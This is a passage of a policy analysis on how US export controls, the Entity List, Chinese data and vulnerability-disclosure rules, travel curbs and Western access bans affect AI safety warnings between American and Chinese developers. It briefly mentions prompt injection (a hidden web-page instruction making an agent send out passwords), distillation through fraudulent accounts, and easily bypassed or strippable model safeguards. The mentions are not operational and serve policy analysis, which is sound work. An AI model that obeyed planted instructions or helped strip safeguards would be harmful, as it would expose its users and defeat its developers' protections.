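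The stronger version of the claim is that legal risk discourages exchanges. The regulations are broad, and applying them takes expertise. BIS can fine a company even for an honest mistake, deliberate violations are crimes, and the June letter showed that officials can adopt a new interpretation without notice. A lawyer who approves an exchange gets little credit if it goes well and much of the blame if it doesn't, so it is often sensible for the lawyer to refuse even a lawful and useful exchange.

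Researchers also face pressure from outside export law. Between 2018 and 2022, under its China Initiative, the Justice Department prosecuted a number of academics over undisclosed ties to China, and several of the cases collapsed. Federal research agencies ask grant applicants to disclose foreign appointments and funding. Since the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the agencies have also had to exclude people in "malign" foreign talent programmes from the projects they fund, although the Act still allows ordinary conference talks and the publication of uncontrolled science. The House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party has publicised thousands of papers that had both American defence funding and Chinese co-authors. Export law seldom restricts open publications like these, but a university researcher who saw the list would still hesitate to co-author a paper with Chinese researchers.

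Company laboratories depend less on federal grants than universities do, but they have more to fear from a letter from members of Congress asking why their staff were helping a Chinese competitor, especially while they are accusing Chinese developers of distillation. An accurate answer about EAR99 would get little press coverage.

Caution therefore explains more of the silence than the law does, at least for warnings and general findings. The law is the main obstacle to sharing closed weights and detailed results on weapons or cyberattacks. A company can make caution less of an obstacle by having its lawyers approve a standard form for the two-page summary in advance, with a list of details to leave out. When a team finds a dangerous fault, the lawyers then need to check only the recipient and a few paragraphs.

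## What changes when a Chinese developer is on the Entity List

BIS put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, so the lawyers who approve that standard form have more to check when the developer is Zhipu. The listing doesn't stop an American team from warning the company, but it limits the help the team can offer afterwards. A laboratory would need a licence to send Zhipu ordinary code that it could send to an unlisted developer without one, and BIS would probably refuse the licence.

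### How BIS lists a company

A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. It can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, according to the notice that listed Zhipu (Federal Register, 2025). To add a company, the committee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has acted, or may act, against American security or foreign policy interests. The company need not have broken any export rule. BIS doesn't have to warn the company or invite comments, and Zhipu's listing took effect on the day BIS published it.

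A committee vote to add a company to the Entity List has no legal effect until the government publishes the listing. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026) reports that the committee approved DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies for listing in 2025. By mid-June 2026 the government still hadn't published those listings, because it didn't want to escalate tensions with Beijing. DeepSeek's status could change at any time, so a lawyer should check the list on the day the team sends anything.

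A listed company can ask the committee to remove it. The committee has 30 days from receiving a request to review it, and the restrictions continue in the meantime. Some requests succeed. BIS removed one organisation in China in November 2025, partly because of commitments to improve export compliance, according to KPMG's *U.S. BIS removes entity, aliases from Entity List* (2025).

### What a listing forbids and what it leaves open

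Each entry sets its own terms. Zhipu's entry requires a licence for "all items subject to the EAR", with a presumption that BIS will refuse. BIS has explained that this phrase includes even EAR99 items, which usually need no licence. The requirement applies to gifts as well as sales, and whether the listed company is the buyer, the final user or only an intermediary.

The listing doesn't apply to anything outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in its *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated in November 2025) that an American company can have some dealings with a listed organisation. Staff can meet with Zhipu, discuss risks in general terms and send it published papers. They can also do fundamental research with it, though the data they bring to the project may need a licence. But BIS treats every transaction with a listed organisation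 as a "red flag", meaning that the company should look more closely before going ahead.

The restrictions also apply to the listed organisation's staff. Showing even EAR99 source code to a Zhipu engineer visiting San Francisco may require a licence. BIS takes a similar view of someone who works for a listed university and also takes a job elsewhere. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie also teaches at Tsinghua, so a team that meets him at a university event would be wise to treat him as Zhipu's representative.

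### The Treasury's and the Pentagon's lists

The Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals is much harsher than the Entity List, though people often call all three lists "sanctions". The Treasury blocks the assets of those on its list, and Americans generally can't deal with them without a licence, according to Harvard's guide *Program and Events FAQ* (2025). If a developer were on that list, the team would need advice from a sanctions lawyer before sending even the two-page summary.

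The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies mainly affects whom the Defense Department buys from. Being listed also damages a company's reputation, but it doesn't create an export licence requirement. The Pentagon added Tencent in January 2025. As of June 2026, the memory-chip maker CXMT was on the Pentagon's list but not on the Entity List, so one listing can't be inferred from the other.

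China also has an export control list. In June 2026 it added ten American companies, barring exports to them of goods with possible military uses, according to Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). The article describes the move as a response to the expansion of an American list of "military-industrial" companies. The ten include drone makers and rare-earth producers, but no AI laboratory.

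### Which developers BIS has listed

Huawei has been on the list since May 2019, when BIS cited allegations that it had violated sanctions on Iran. That October BIS added SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek over the surveillance and repression of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. All three later signed the Alliance commitments.

The listing of Zhipu and nine related companies took effect on January 16, 2025. The stated reason was that they advance China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". The notice doesn't name a military customer or project. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and wouldn't materially affect its business, according to a translation in *Zhipu AI*, a post in the Geopolitechs newsletter. The post calls Zhipu the first Chinese developer of large language models on the list.

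The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute that develops models and runs a large annual conference, was added to the Entity List on March 25. It says it has published about 200 models. In *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security accuses BAAI of acquiring, or trying to acquire, American items to support China's military modernisation, and of developing large models and advanced chips for defence purposes. BAAI called the decision a mistake (Chen, *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI*) and pointed to its part in international dialogues on AI safety (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*).

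BIS published no additions to the Entity List between October 2025 and mid-June 2026. Readers can check for later additions by searching the current list by name and address, though addresses can mislead. The listed addresses of Zhipu and BAAI include neighbouring buildings at No. 1 Zhongguancun East Road in Beijing, and BIS considers it a red flag when an unlisted company shares an address with a listed one.

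### What the listing did to Zhipu's foreign contacts

MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted the day after the listing that it would probably affect international cooperation. It isn't clear whether the listing ended any of Zhipu's safety contacts, because a foreign laboratory that cut off contact would have had no reason to announce it.

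The limited public evidence suggests that being on the Entity List changes little. Zhipu said it would keep taking part in global AI under "the highest safety standards", and it remained on the list of Seoul signatories. It then failed to publish the safety framework it had promised, but so did MiniMax and 01.AI, which BIS hadn't put on the Entity List when they signed.

### Subsidiaries and the 50 percent rule

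Whether the listing applies depends on which Zhipu company the team writes to. The listing currently doesn't cover a legally separate subsidiary that BIS hasn't named, unless the subsidiary acts as a front for its parent. A branch or division counts as part of the listed company.

In September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, often called the 50 percent rule, to close this gap. It automatically extends a listing to any foreign company in which listed organisations directly or indirectly own at least half. That November, BIS suspended the rule for one year as part of a deal in which China suspended restrictions on rare earth exports, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). On November 9, 2026, BIS extended the suspension through January 10, 2027, Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports. The rule will return after that without another extension,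 though the National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* says it will take effect on January 10, so a careful company would treat January 9 as the last safe day.

Suppose Zhipu owns 30 percent of a Beijing company that tests AI models, BAAI owns 20 percent, and unlisted investors own the rest. The testing company is unrestricted while the rule is suspended. Once the rule returns, BIS will add the two listed owners' stakes together, and the company will be restricted because they total 50 percent, the minimum for the rule to apply.

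The testing company would then face the strictest terms that apply to any of its listed owners. BAAI's listing has a "footnote 4" designation, which extends the licence requirement to certain items made abroad with American technology. Geopolitechs reports that Zhipu has this designation too, but Zhipu's entry in the Federal Register doesn't include it. The testing company would therefore face the terms that apply to BAAI, its smaller listed owner.

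If the testing company owned 60 percent of a second firm, the rule would also apply to that firm, even though the listed owners' combined share of it would be only 30 percent (half of 60). If BAAI sold 1 percent of the testing company, the listed owners' total there would fall to 49 percent and the rule would no longer apply to either firm. BIS would still see the large minority stake as a red flag, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*. If the American company knew that Zhipu owned part of a firm but not how much, it would have to find out the size of the stake or apply for a licence.

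### Institutions that go further than the law

In May 2019, after Huawei was listed, the IEEE, an American engineering society that publishes many of the main journals in electronics and computing, told its editors not to use Huawei employees as peer reviewers. It feared that showing them unpublished papers would break the export rules. Chinese scientists protested. In early June, after the Commerce Department clarified how the rules applied to publishing, the IEEE lifted the restriction.

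The regulations already allowed authors to send a manuscript to foreign reviewers if they intended to publish it. The IEEE's worry about the days-old listing was plausible, and excluding Huawei's staff must have looked safer than waiting for an answer. An AI lab's lawyers could easily make the same choice about a message to Zhipu.

Some institutions have made such caution their normal policy. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, generally declines visits, lectures and staff exchanges with listed organisations, according to its *Steps and Considerations for Review of Transactions and Activities with Entities*. Its managers can approve exceptions after an export review. The guidance says that when no law forbids an activity, the decision is ultimately about risk, and it suggests asking what the institution risks by not engaging. That question should carry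 a lot of weight when the activity is a warning about a dangerous model.

### The four items if the developer is Zhipu

| Item | Unlisted private developer | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|
| Two-page summary | Send it | Send it, after a lawyer confirms that it contains no technology covered by the EAR |
| Unpublished test results and questions | Send the scores; have an expert and a lawyer check the rest | Send the scores; anything the EAR cover needs a licence, even if it is EAR99 |
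| Safeguard classifier code | Probably lawful without a licence | Needs a licence, which BIS would probably refuse |
| User chat logs | Don't send them; rewrite the requests | The same, and check that the rewritten requests contain no covered technology |

The listing affects the classifier most. The laboratory could avoid needing a licence by publishing the code, but attackers could then download it too, and the laboratory would lose control of its technology. It makes more sense to publish a description of the method and let Zhipu's engineers write their own classifier.

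Follow-up calls need more care than the first message. If Zhipu's engineers ask how to repair the fault, a detailed answer based on the laboratory's unpublished methods could count as technology that needs a licence. The American engineers can prepare by collecting published papers on the problem and using only those papers in their answers.

If the team gives Concordia AI the classifier code knowing that it will go to Zhipu, the laboratory still needs a licence. Sending the code to Moonshot through BAAI would also require a licence, because BAAI is listed, even if Moonshot could have received it directly without one.

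### Does listing a safety signatory discourage others?

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments at the summit, and BIS listed it less than eight months later. Another developer's board could reasonably conclude that signing brings foreign attention but no protection. Related criticism of BAAI's listing includes The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025), which argued that the listing would likely make it harder for countries to work together on AI's risks.

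The next signatures count against the strongest version of this argument. MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments 22 days after Zhipu's listing took effect, so the listing didn't deter every company. But both may have decided to sign before January, and a company that decided not to sign would have left no public record of its reasons.

The national-security reply is that BIS listed Zhipu for alleged military work, which a safety promise wouldn't excuse. When BIS listed BAAI, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States wouldn't let adversaries use American technology to strengthen their militaries, according to *US slaps trade restrictions on dozens of entities with eye on China*. If signing a safety text protected a company from being listed, every military supplier would have a reason to sign. A model with excellent safeguards against misuse by terrorists could also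 be useful to an army.

The reply is right in principle, but Washington's use of the list weakens it. BIS gave a one-sentence reason for listing Zhipu, so other developers can't tell what conduct to avoid. DeepSeek stayed off the list while the two governments managed their trade dispute, although an American official had accused it of supporting China's military and intelligence operations. NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek Spared For Now* reports that China's foreign ministry accuses Washington of abusing the list to suppress Chinese companies. Even a Chinese executive who doesn't accept that charge can notice that trade talks seem to matter more than a company's safety record.

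BIS could reduce the harm to safety work without removing Zhipu from the list. Some entries require licences only for items on the Commerce Control List, and a similar change to Zhipu's entry would let it receive EAR99 safety code without a licence while advanced chips stayed restricted. The committee has changed entries to help cooperation before. In the notice that listed Zhipu, it also removed three Indian nuclear organisations to support joint energy research. But India is a US partner, and every department on the committee would have to agree to a change for Zhipu.

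## What Chinese law and politics let a company share

American export rules govern what a team may send to Zhipu or Moonshot, but the company's reply falls under Chinese rules. Few of them forbid a short, general answer. But several depend on terms as broad as "national security and interests", and a mistake can get the engineer who replied in trouble as well as the company. A Chinese lawyer therefore has good reason to advise against replying at all.

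### Data, secrets and espionage

The Data Security Law of 2021 grades data by the harm a leak could do, under a system that Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call "data classification and hierarchical protection" in *Cybersecurity 2026*. Article 21 sets up the grades, and Article 31 governs the export of "important data", which requires a security assessment by the internet regulator. In March 2024 the regulator narrowed this duty, so that a company must request an assessment only if the authorities have told it that its data are important or have published a notice saying so. Under this rule, a developer would usually not need an assessment to export test results for its own model.

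Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids anyone to give data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. An American laboratory is neither, but a Chinese developer's lawyer may wonder who else will see the developer's reply, so the laboratory should say at the start whether any government office will see it.

The Personal Information Protection Law matters mainly for chat logs. Article 38 lists the ways to send personal data abroad, including a security assessment and a standard contract. DigiChina (2024) describes the contract as the less burdensome of the two. The 2024 rules exempt most companies that export ordinary personal data on fewer than 100,000 people in a year, but the exemption doesn't cover sensitive data such as medical or financial details, which people often type into chatbots. Article 39 also calls for each person's separate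 consent. A Chinese developer therefore shouldn't send its users' conversations to America, just as the American team shouldn't send its users' conversations to China.

The internet regulator has recently applied data law to DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the developers a team is most likely to write to. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports that the regulator is investigating whether both companies passed sensitive user data to Claude. Anthropic made the allegation in its September 10, 2026 report on distillation. NDTV Profit's *China Probes AI Startups DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Claude Data Routing, Breaches* gives Anthropic's figures: more than 12.1 million exchanges from DeepSeek over 14 days in July, and nearly 300,000 customer requests from Moonshot over ten days. The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over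 potential data leaks* reports that officials visited both companies' offices to interview executives and staff because Beijing feared that military, police and corporate information had reached the United States.

The figures are a competitor's allegations. But an engineer at Moonshot who receives an email from Anthropic will remember that Anthropic's last report about the company led officials to scrutinize it.

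Two older laws carry heavier penalties. Article 13 of the State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, allows the state to classify scientific and technological matters. A private developer's own test results are unlikely to be state secrets, though results from work for the army or the police could be. The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, is broader. Its definition of espionage in Article 4 includes illegally giving foreigners state secrets, intelligence, and other documents or data "related to national security and interests". The law doesn't list which documents or data qualify. A prosecution over an email about a repaired safeguard would be surprising, but a cautious employee will want a manager's written permission before sending one.

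A developer that wants to answer can point to Article 6 of the State Council's 2024 Network Data Security Management Regulations for some official encouragement. The article commits the state to promoting international exchange and cooperation on data security.

### Technology exports and foreign sanctions

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. In 2020 the government added some AI technologies to the part that requires a licence, including interactive interfaces such as speech recognition and systems that recommend content to individual users. These entries do not cover a description of a fault, but they might cover training code or the weights of a closed model, so a developer would check the catalogue before sending either.

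The laws against foreign sanctions could surprise a team, because they affect the paperwork around an exchange. Article 12 of the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organisations to carry out, or help carry out, discriminatory measures that a foreign country takes against Chinese citizens or organisations. In April 2026 the State Council added regulations on supply-chain security and on foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction. Trivium China's *Caught in the crossfire* (2026) says both sets of regulations sharply expand officials' powers to counter foreign sanctions and export controls. But BISI's *What China's New Supply Chain Regulations Mean to Multinational Corporations* argues that the supply-chain rules largely overlap with powers the government already had.

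An American lawyer may want the developer to state in writing who will see the team's material. If the statement says that the developer won't share the material with Zhipu because Zhipu is on the Entity List, the developer's lawyer could reasonably fear that signing it would help enforce an American sanction. It is uncertain whether Article 12 covers such a statement. The team can avoid the question by asking for the names of the people who will receive the material, without mentioning any company that must not receive it.

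### Two days to tell the ministry

China's tightest deadline applies to software vulnerabilities, flaws in code that an attacker can exploit. The industry ministry, the internet regulator and the police ministry issued rules on them in July 2021, which took effect that September. Scott, Bracket and colleagues (2022), in *Dragon Tails*, reprint the whole text in a machine translation. Five provisions matter here:

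- **Article 5** requires companies that provide network products to keep a channel open for reports of vulnerabilities, and to keep logs of the reports for at least six months.
- **Article 7(2)** gives a provider two days to report a vulnerability in its product to the industry ministry's platform. The report must include the product, the version, and the flaw's technical characteristics and likely harm.
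- **Article 7(3)** and the paragraph after it require the provider to organise a repair, and the platform to pass the report to a national notification centre and the national computer emergency response team.
- **Article 9(1)** forbids publication before the provider has a repair, unless the ministries evaluate the case and publish it themselves.
- **Article 9(7)** forbids giving information about an undisclosed vulnerability to any overseas organisation or person except the provider of the product.

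The two days start when the provider discovers the flaw or learns of it from someone else, so they can start with a warning from America.

In *Sleight of hand*, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) traced who can read the report after it is submitted. They found that the emergency response team's partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. They argue that the rules give state hackers access to flaws that nobody has repaired yet. Microsoft reported in 2022 that hacking groups based in China were using more such flaws, and considered the rules a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso concede that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend, but the ministry's access exists whether or not hackers have used it much.

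This affects the team's unpublished test results. Suppose the dangerous task is finding software flaws, and the fine-tuned model found real ones in a product that hospitals use. The team must leave those flaws out of anything it sends to the developer and report them to the product's maker instead.

### How Alibaba Cloud was punished

On November 24, 2021, Chen Zhaojun, a security researcher at Alibaba Cloud, emailed the Apache Software Foundation about a severe flaw in Log4j. Apache's volunteers maintain Log4j, a free component that programs use to record events. By some estimates, a tenth of the world's digital systems were vulnerable. Chen wrote again by December 9 to warn that people had begun discussing the flaw on security forums. Scott and colleagues consider this good practice by the field's usual standards.

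Later that December the industry ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information on cyber threats, apparently because the company hadn't told the ministry promptly. It is unclear whether the ministry relied on the new rules or on a clause in its contract with Alibaba, but an anonymous source told Scott and colleagues that the contract was more likely.

Article 9(7) of the rules lets a researcher tell a foreign company about a flaw in its own product, although people sometimes cite the case as proof that Chinese researchers may not warn foreigners. Schneier (2021), in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits*, also reads the rules as allowing this. He says that anyone in China who finds a flaw must tell the government, but this is broader than the text, since Article 7 puts that duty on the provider and Article 10 only encourages other finders to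 report. The ministry punished Alibaba even though it hadn't made Log4j, so companies have reason to follow Schneier's broader reading and tell the ministry no later than they tell the foreign maker.

The damage to global security research seems smaller than many people expected. Scott and colleagues compared public records of who had reported flaws to companies such as Microsoft and Red Hat before and after the rules, and found some effect, but not a large or consistent one. According to Cary and Del Rosso, the study also showed that reports of flaws from certain foreign firms fell significantly after the US government put them on the Entity List. That is better evidence that listings discourage safety contact than anything in Zhipu's public record.

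### Do the rules cover flaws in AI models?

The text never mentions AI. Article 2 covers "network products (including hardware and software)", and the answer probably depends on the kind of flaw.

The rules cover a bug in the program that runs a chatbot that lets a stranger read other people's conversations, because it is an ordinary software vulnerability. A hidden instruction on a web page that makes an AI agent send out its user's passwords is newer, but it works much like a conventional attack, so a careful developer would report it.

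The fault in the case fits the rules worst. The attacker downloads the model lawfully and changes his own copy, so he doesn't break into anything. The rules also assume that the provider can issue a repair for users to install, but the provider can't repair copies whose owners want the fault. The rules therefore probably don't cover it. A developer might report it anyway, because the Log4j case gives companies more reason to fear reporting too late than reporting too much.

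If the rules do apply, the American team can still warn the developer, but the developer's reply is restricted. Under Article 9(7), the developer could not safely send the team undisclosed details, such as a second way to produce the fault, because the team is not the model's provider. The same article would let the developer warn OpenAI if it found the fault in one of OpenAI's open-weight models, since OpenAI is the provider of that product.

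The team should therefore assume that the industry ministry may see its two-page summary within two days. Writing to the developer instead of CAICT doesn't guarantee that the state won't see it. American companies with offices in China should send the warning from the United States. Linklaters, a law firm, points out that the two-day rule covers American groups' Chinese subsidiaries, which could then struggle to also comply with American rules on cyber exports.

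### Travel

A private meeting would avoid some of the problems of a written reply, but senior Chinese staff can't easily attend one abroad. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, though they had not banned it outright. By May 2026, some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval before any trip overseas, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report carried by the Straits Times and based on unnamed sources. Officials chose people for their importance to the country, so rank alone doesn't show who needs approval.

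In September the government extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that separate rules, which took effect on September 15, allow exit bans on people whom officials consider a danger to industrial or technological security.

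The restrictions don't forbid video calls, but an engineer hoping for approval to attend a conference may not want a record of private calls with an American laboratory. If a Chinese guest cancels late, the team should offer a call or a visit by a junior colleague before drawing conclusions about the company, especially since Western visa rules also cause cancellations.

### Manus

Manus makes an AI agent. Its Chinese parent, Butterfly Effect, moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore before Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy Manus for $2 billion. The deal closed early in 2026. Chinese regulators began examining it in January, and in March they stopped two co-founders from leaving China, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. In April the state planning commission ordered the companies to cancel the sale.

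Meta said that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law" (Associated Press, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026), but after China's order it gave way, and by June it had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus (Lee, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*, 2026). In August, Manus said it would become an independent company again (China Daily, *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through*, 2026).

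The Manus order concerned the purchase of a company and its technology, which is very different from telling a company about a fault, and nothing in it suggests that Beijing objects to warnings. But the case does show that dealing with a Chinese developer's Singapore office is not a reliable way to avoid Chinese law. The authorities were able to act against Manus after it had moved to Singapore, partly because its founders still travelled to China. Both companies' lawyers will now think of Manus when they consider any arrangement in which technology moves steadily from a Chinese developer to an American one, even for safety.

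### The fear of containment

Many of these rules stem from a suspicion that Americans will use AI safety to hold China back. Yuyuantantian, the state-linked account, warned before the September talks that they could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*. Xi Jinping had expressed the concern more formally in July, when he said that AI must always stay under human control and opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above others'.

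The suspicion has some basis, since Amodei's essay pairs a slowdown with tighter chip controls. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that Beijing is likely to assess the competitive effects of such a proposal along with its safety benefits. He also thinks that in its sharp reply to Amodei in September, the foreign ministry was responding to Amodei's framing and took no position on any particular way of slowing down. If he is right, Chinese officials have left more room for practical cooperation than the reply suggested.

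A team can warn a developer about one model without asking it to slow down, but the developer may still worry that the finding will turn up later in a congressional hearing or an Entity List notice. The team can't promise that it won't, because it doesn't control what the US government does with published work. It can keep a promise to tell the developer who else has the summary, to give the date of any publication, and to leave the developer's reply out of lobbying by the team's own company.

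### What the developer can send back

The table assumes a private developer with no military or police work on the model in question.

| Reply | Main Chinese rule | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation of receipt and a contact's name | None that would normally prevent it | Send it |
| Published papers and system cards | None, as they are already public | Send them |
| News that the next version contains a repair | Vulnerability rules, if they apply | Easiest once the version is out |
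| Undisclosed details of the fault | Article 9(7) of the vulnerability rules; **uncertain** for AI models | Hold until a lawyer or the ministry agrees |
| Unpublished test results | Data Security Law | Usually lawful for ordinary results, after a lawyer's review |
| Training code or closed weights | Technology export catalogue | May need a licence; the company would refuse anyway |
| User chat logs | Personal Information Protection Law | Don't send them |

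The team most needs a first reply, so its message should ask only for that, and an engineer should be able to answer in one line without describing any technology. The team can send the message to the channel that Article 5 requires, which gives the developer's staff an ordinary reason to open and log it.

Even so, the developer may say nothing. Its lawyer may still be reading the message, the company may have reported the fault to the ministry and be waiting for instructions, or the engineer may have fixed the problem and decided that thanking an American competitor wasn't worth the risk. An outsider can't tell any of these from indifference, so a week of silence is very weak evidence about whether the developer takes safety seriously.

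The model's later behavior is better evidence of a warning's effect than whether the developer replies. If the developer's online service starts refusing the dangerous requests, or the fault is harder to reproduce in the next open release, the warning may have worked even if nobody replied. If two releases go by with no change, the team that sent the warning can fairly conclude that it didn't reach anyone able to act on it, or that those it reached chose not to act.

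The weights come out in only eleven days, so the team can't wait for that evidence. In its first message, it should say that if it hasn't had a reply by a set date, perhaps three working days away, it will try Concordia AI for another contact. That way, a developer that can't reply at least knows what will happen next.

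## How Western developers bar Chinese firms and state-linked users

The American safety team needed no permission to look for the fault, because the Chinese developer had put the model's weights online. That developer's engineers would need an account to look for the same fault in Claude or GPT, and Anthropic and OpenAI refuse to serve them. The two companies have tightened their bans mainly because of distillation and espionage. They didn't design the bans to stop safety work, but the bans leave a Chinese developer hardly able to check anything an American one tells it.

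### The rules

OpenAI restricts access by location. It lists the countries and territories where customers may use its API, the interface through which other software sends requests to its models. The list excludes mainland China and Hong Kong. OpenAI's *Supported Countries and Territories* warns that anyone who uses or offers the service in an unlisted place may lose their account. In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China that it would start blocking their traffic, which BNN Bloomberg (2024) describes as enforcement of an existing policy. Chen reports that the block was due to begin on July 9. Alibaba and Zhipu promptly invited the affected developers to switch to their own models.

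Google also offers its Gemini API only in listed countries, and mainland China was not among them in 2025. The list may have changed since then.

Anthropic restricts access by ownership as well as location. On September 4, 2025, it barred any company controlled by owners in a country where Claude isn't available, even if the company operates elsewhere. This includes companies more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in such a country. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives as the main reason that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of what the people who work there would prefer. It also mentions distillation.

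### How the ownership test works

Suppose a Shenzhen company owns 70 percent of a software firm in Singapore. The firm's staff and customers are all in Singapore, which OpenAI supports, so OpenAI's country list alone doesn't exclude it. Anthropic's rule does, because the Shenzhen company owns more than half of the firm. If the Singapore firm opened a wholly owned office in Germany, Anthropic's rule would bar that office too, since the Shenzhen company would indirectly own most of it.

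If the Shenzhen company cut its stake in the Singapore firm to exactly 50 percent, the firm would pass Anthropic's percentage test. It would still fail the US government's suspended Affiliates Rule, which starts at 50 percent. But Anthropic gives the percentage only as one example of control, so it could reasonably bar the firm if the Shenzhen company could still appoint most of the board.

The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, says that Chinese companies have a growing number of subsidiaries in Singapore and that the rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

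The test doesn't depend on anyone's nationality, unlike the American rule on deemed exports. A Chinese citizen at a British university can use Claude, but a British engineer at the Singapore firm can't use it for work.

### The accusations

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said they had been victims of distillation, according to Lawfare. Google's example was fairly small, at 100,000 queries to Gemini. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) blamed DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges.

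The US government then took up the complaint. In April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science office, sent federal agencies a memo accusing actors based mostly in China of copying American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). TechRadar reports that the State Department asked its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments.

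On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory against six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. The agencies said the companies had used millions of requests since late 2024 to extract billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies accused Moonshot of distilling 18 American models and said Beijing tacitly encourages the practice but doesn't direct it. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that they also disputed DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because, they said, it leaves out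 the true cost of the distilled data.

Two days later, Anthropic published new figures and accused seven developers. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists the developers.

| Developer | Exchanges, Anthropic's February figures | Exchanges, Anthropic's September figures | In the agencies' advisory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | More than 151 million, May to July | Yes |
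| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | More than 23 million, May to July | Yes |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | More than 12.1 million in 14 days of July | Yes |
| Zhipu | Not accused | More than 3.4 million, June and July | Yes |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Accused | Yes |
| StepFun | Not accused | Not accused | Yes |
| Xiaomi and SenseTime | Not accused | Accused | No |

Alibaba accounts for about three quarters of the nearly 200 million exchanges in the September total. But the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a model gained, because a few thousand good answers to hard problems could teach it more than millions of routine ones.

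### Denials and doubts

Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called the advisory a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry". None of the six companies immediately answered requests for comment (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). Moonshot had already attributed Kimi K3's gains to changes in its architecture.

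Chinese officials were more accommodating in private. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Khaleej Times, reports that when US Commerce Department officials complained at a meeting in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but promised nothing concrete.

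Reuters also points out that distillation is not illegal and can't reproduce everything a leading model can do. CyberScoop adds that the American developers now complaining of copying face lawsuits themselves from artists and publishers over their training material. The comparison is awkward for the developers, but it doesn't disprove their accusations or settle the argument over security. An article in Just Security bases the case for government action mainly on keeping distilled capabilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems, which would matter even if no intellectual property law applied.

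The attributions are harder to assess because outsiders can't check the underlying records. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its February findings, partly because some account records matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and other companies had seen the same activity. But Anthropic also has something to gain, since it argues in the same statement that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, which it already wanted.

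Two pieces of outside evidence suggest the accusations are at least partly right. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and company documents and found that distilling American models had become a mainstream industrial practice. That finding doesn't confirm Anthropic's numbers or show that anyone used false accounts. An anonymous source familiar with Zhipu told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay its GLM-5.5 model, according to The Business Times. If that is true, Zhipu had been relying to some extent on other companies' models.

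Anthropic also argues on safety grounds that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It cites the example of Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Anthropic says Zhipu distilled cyber skills from American models while developing it, and that Anthropic's researchers found its safeguards easy to bypass, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*. The weakness may have little to do with distillation, since people can strip the safeguards from an open model however it was trained. But distillation could bring dangerous cyber skills to an open model sooner.

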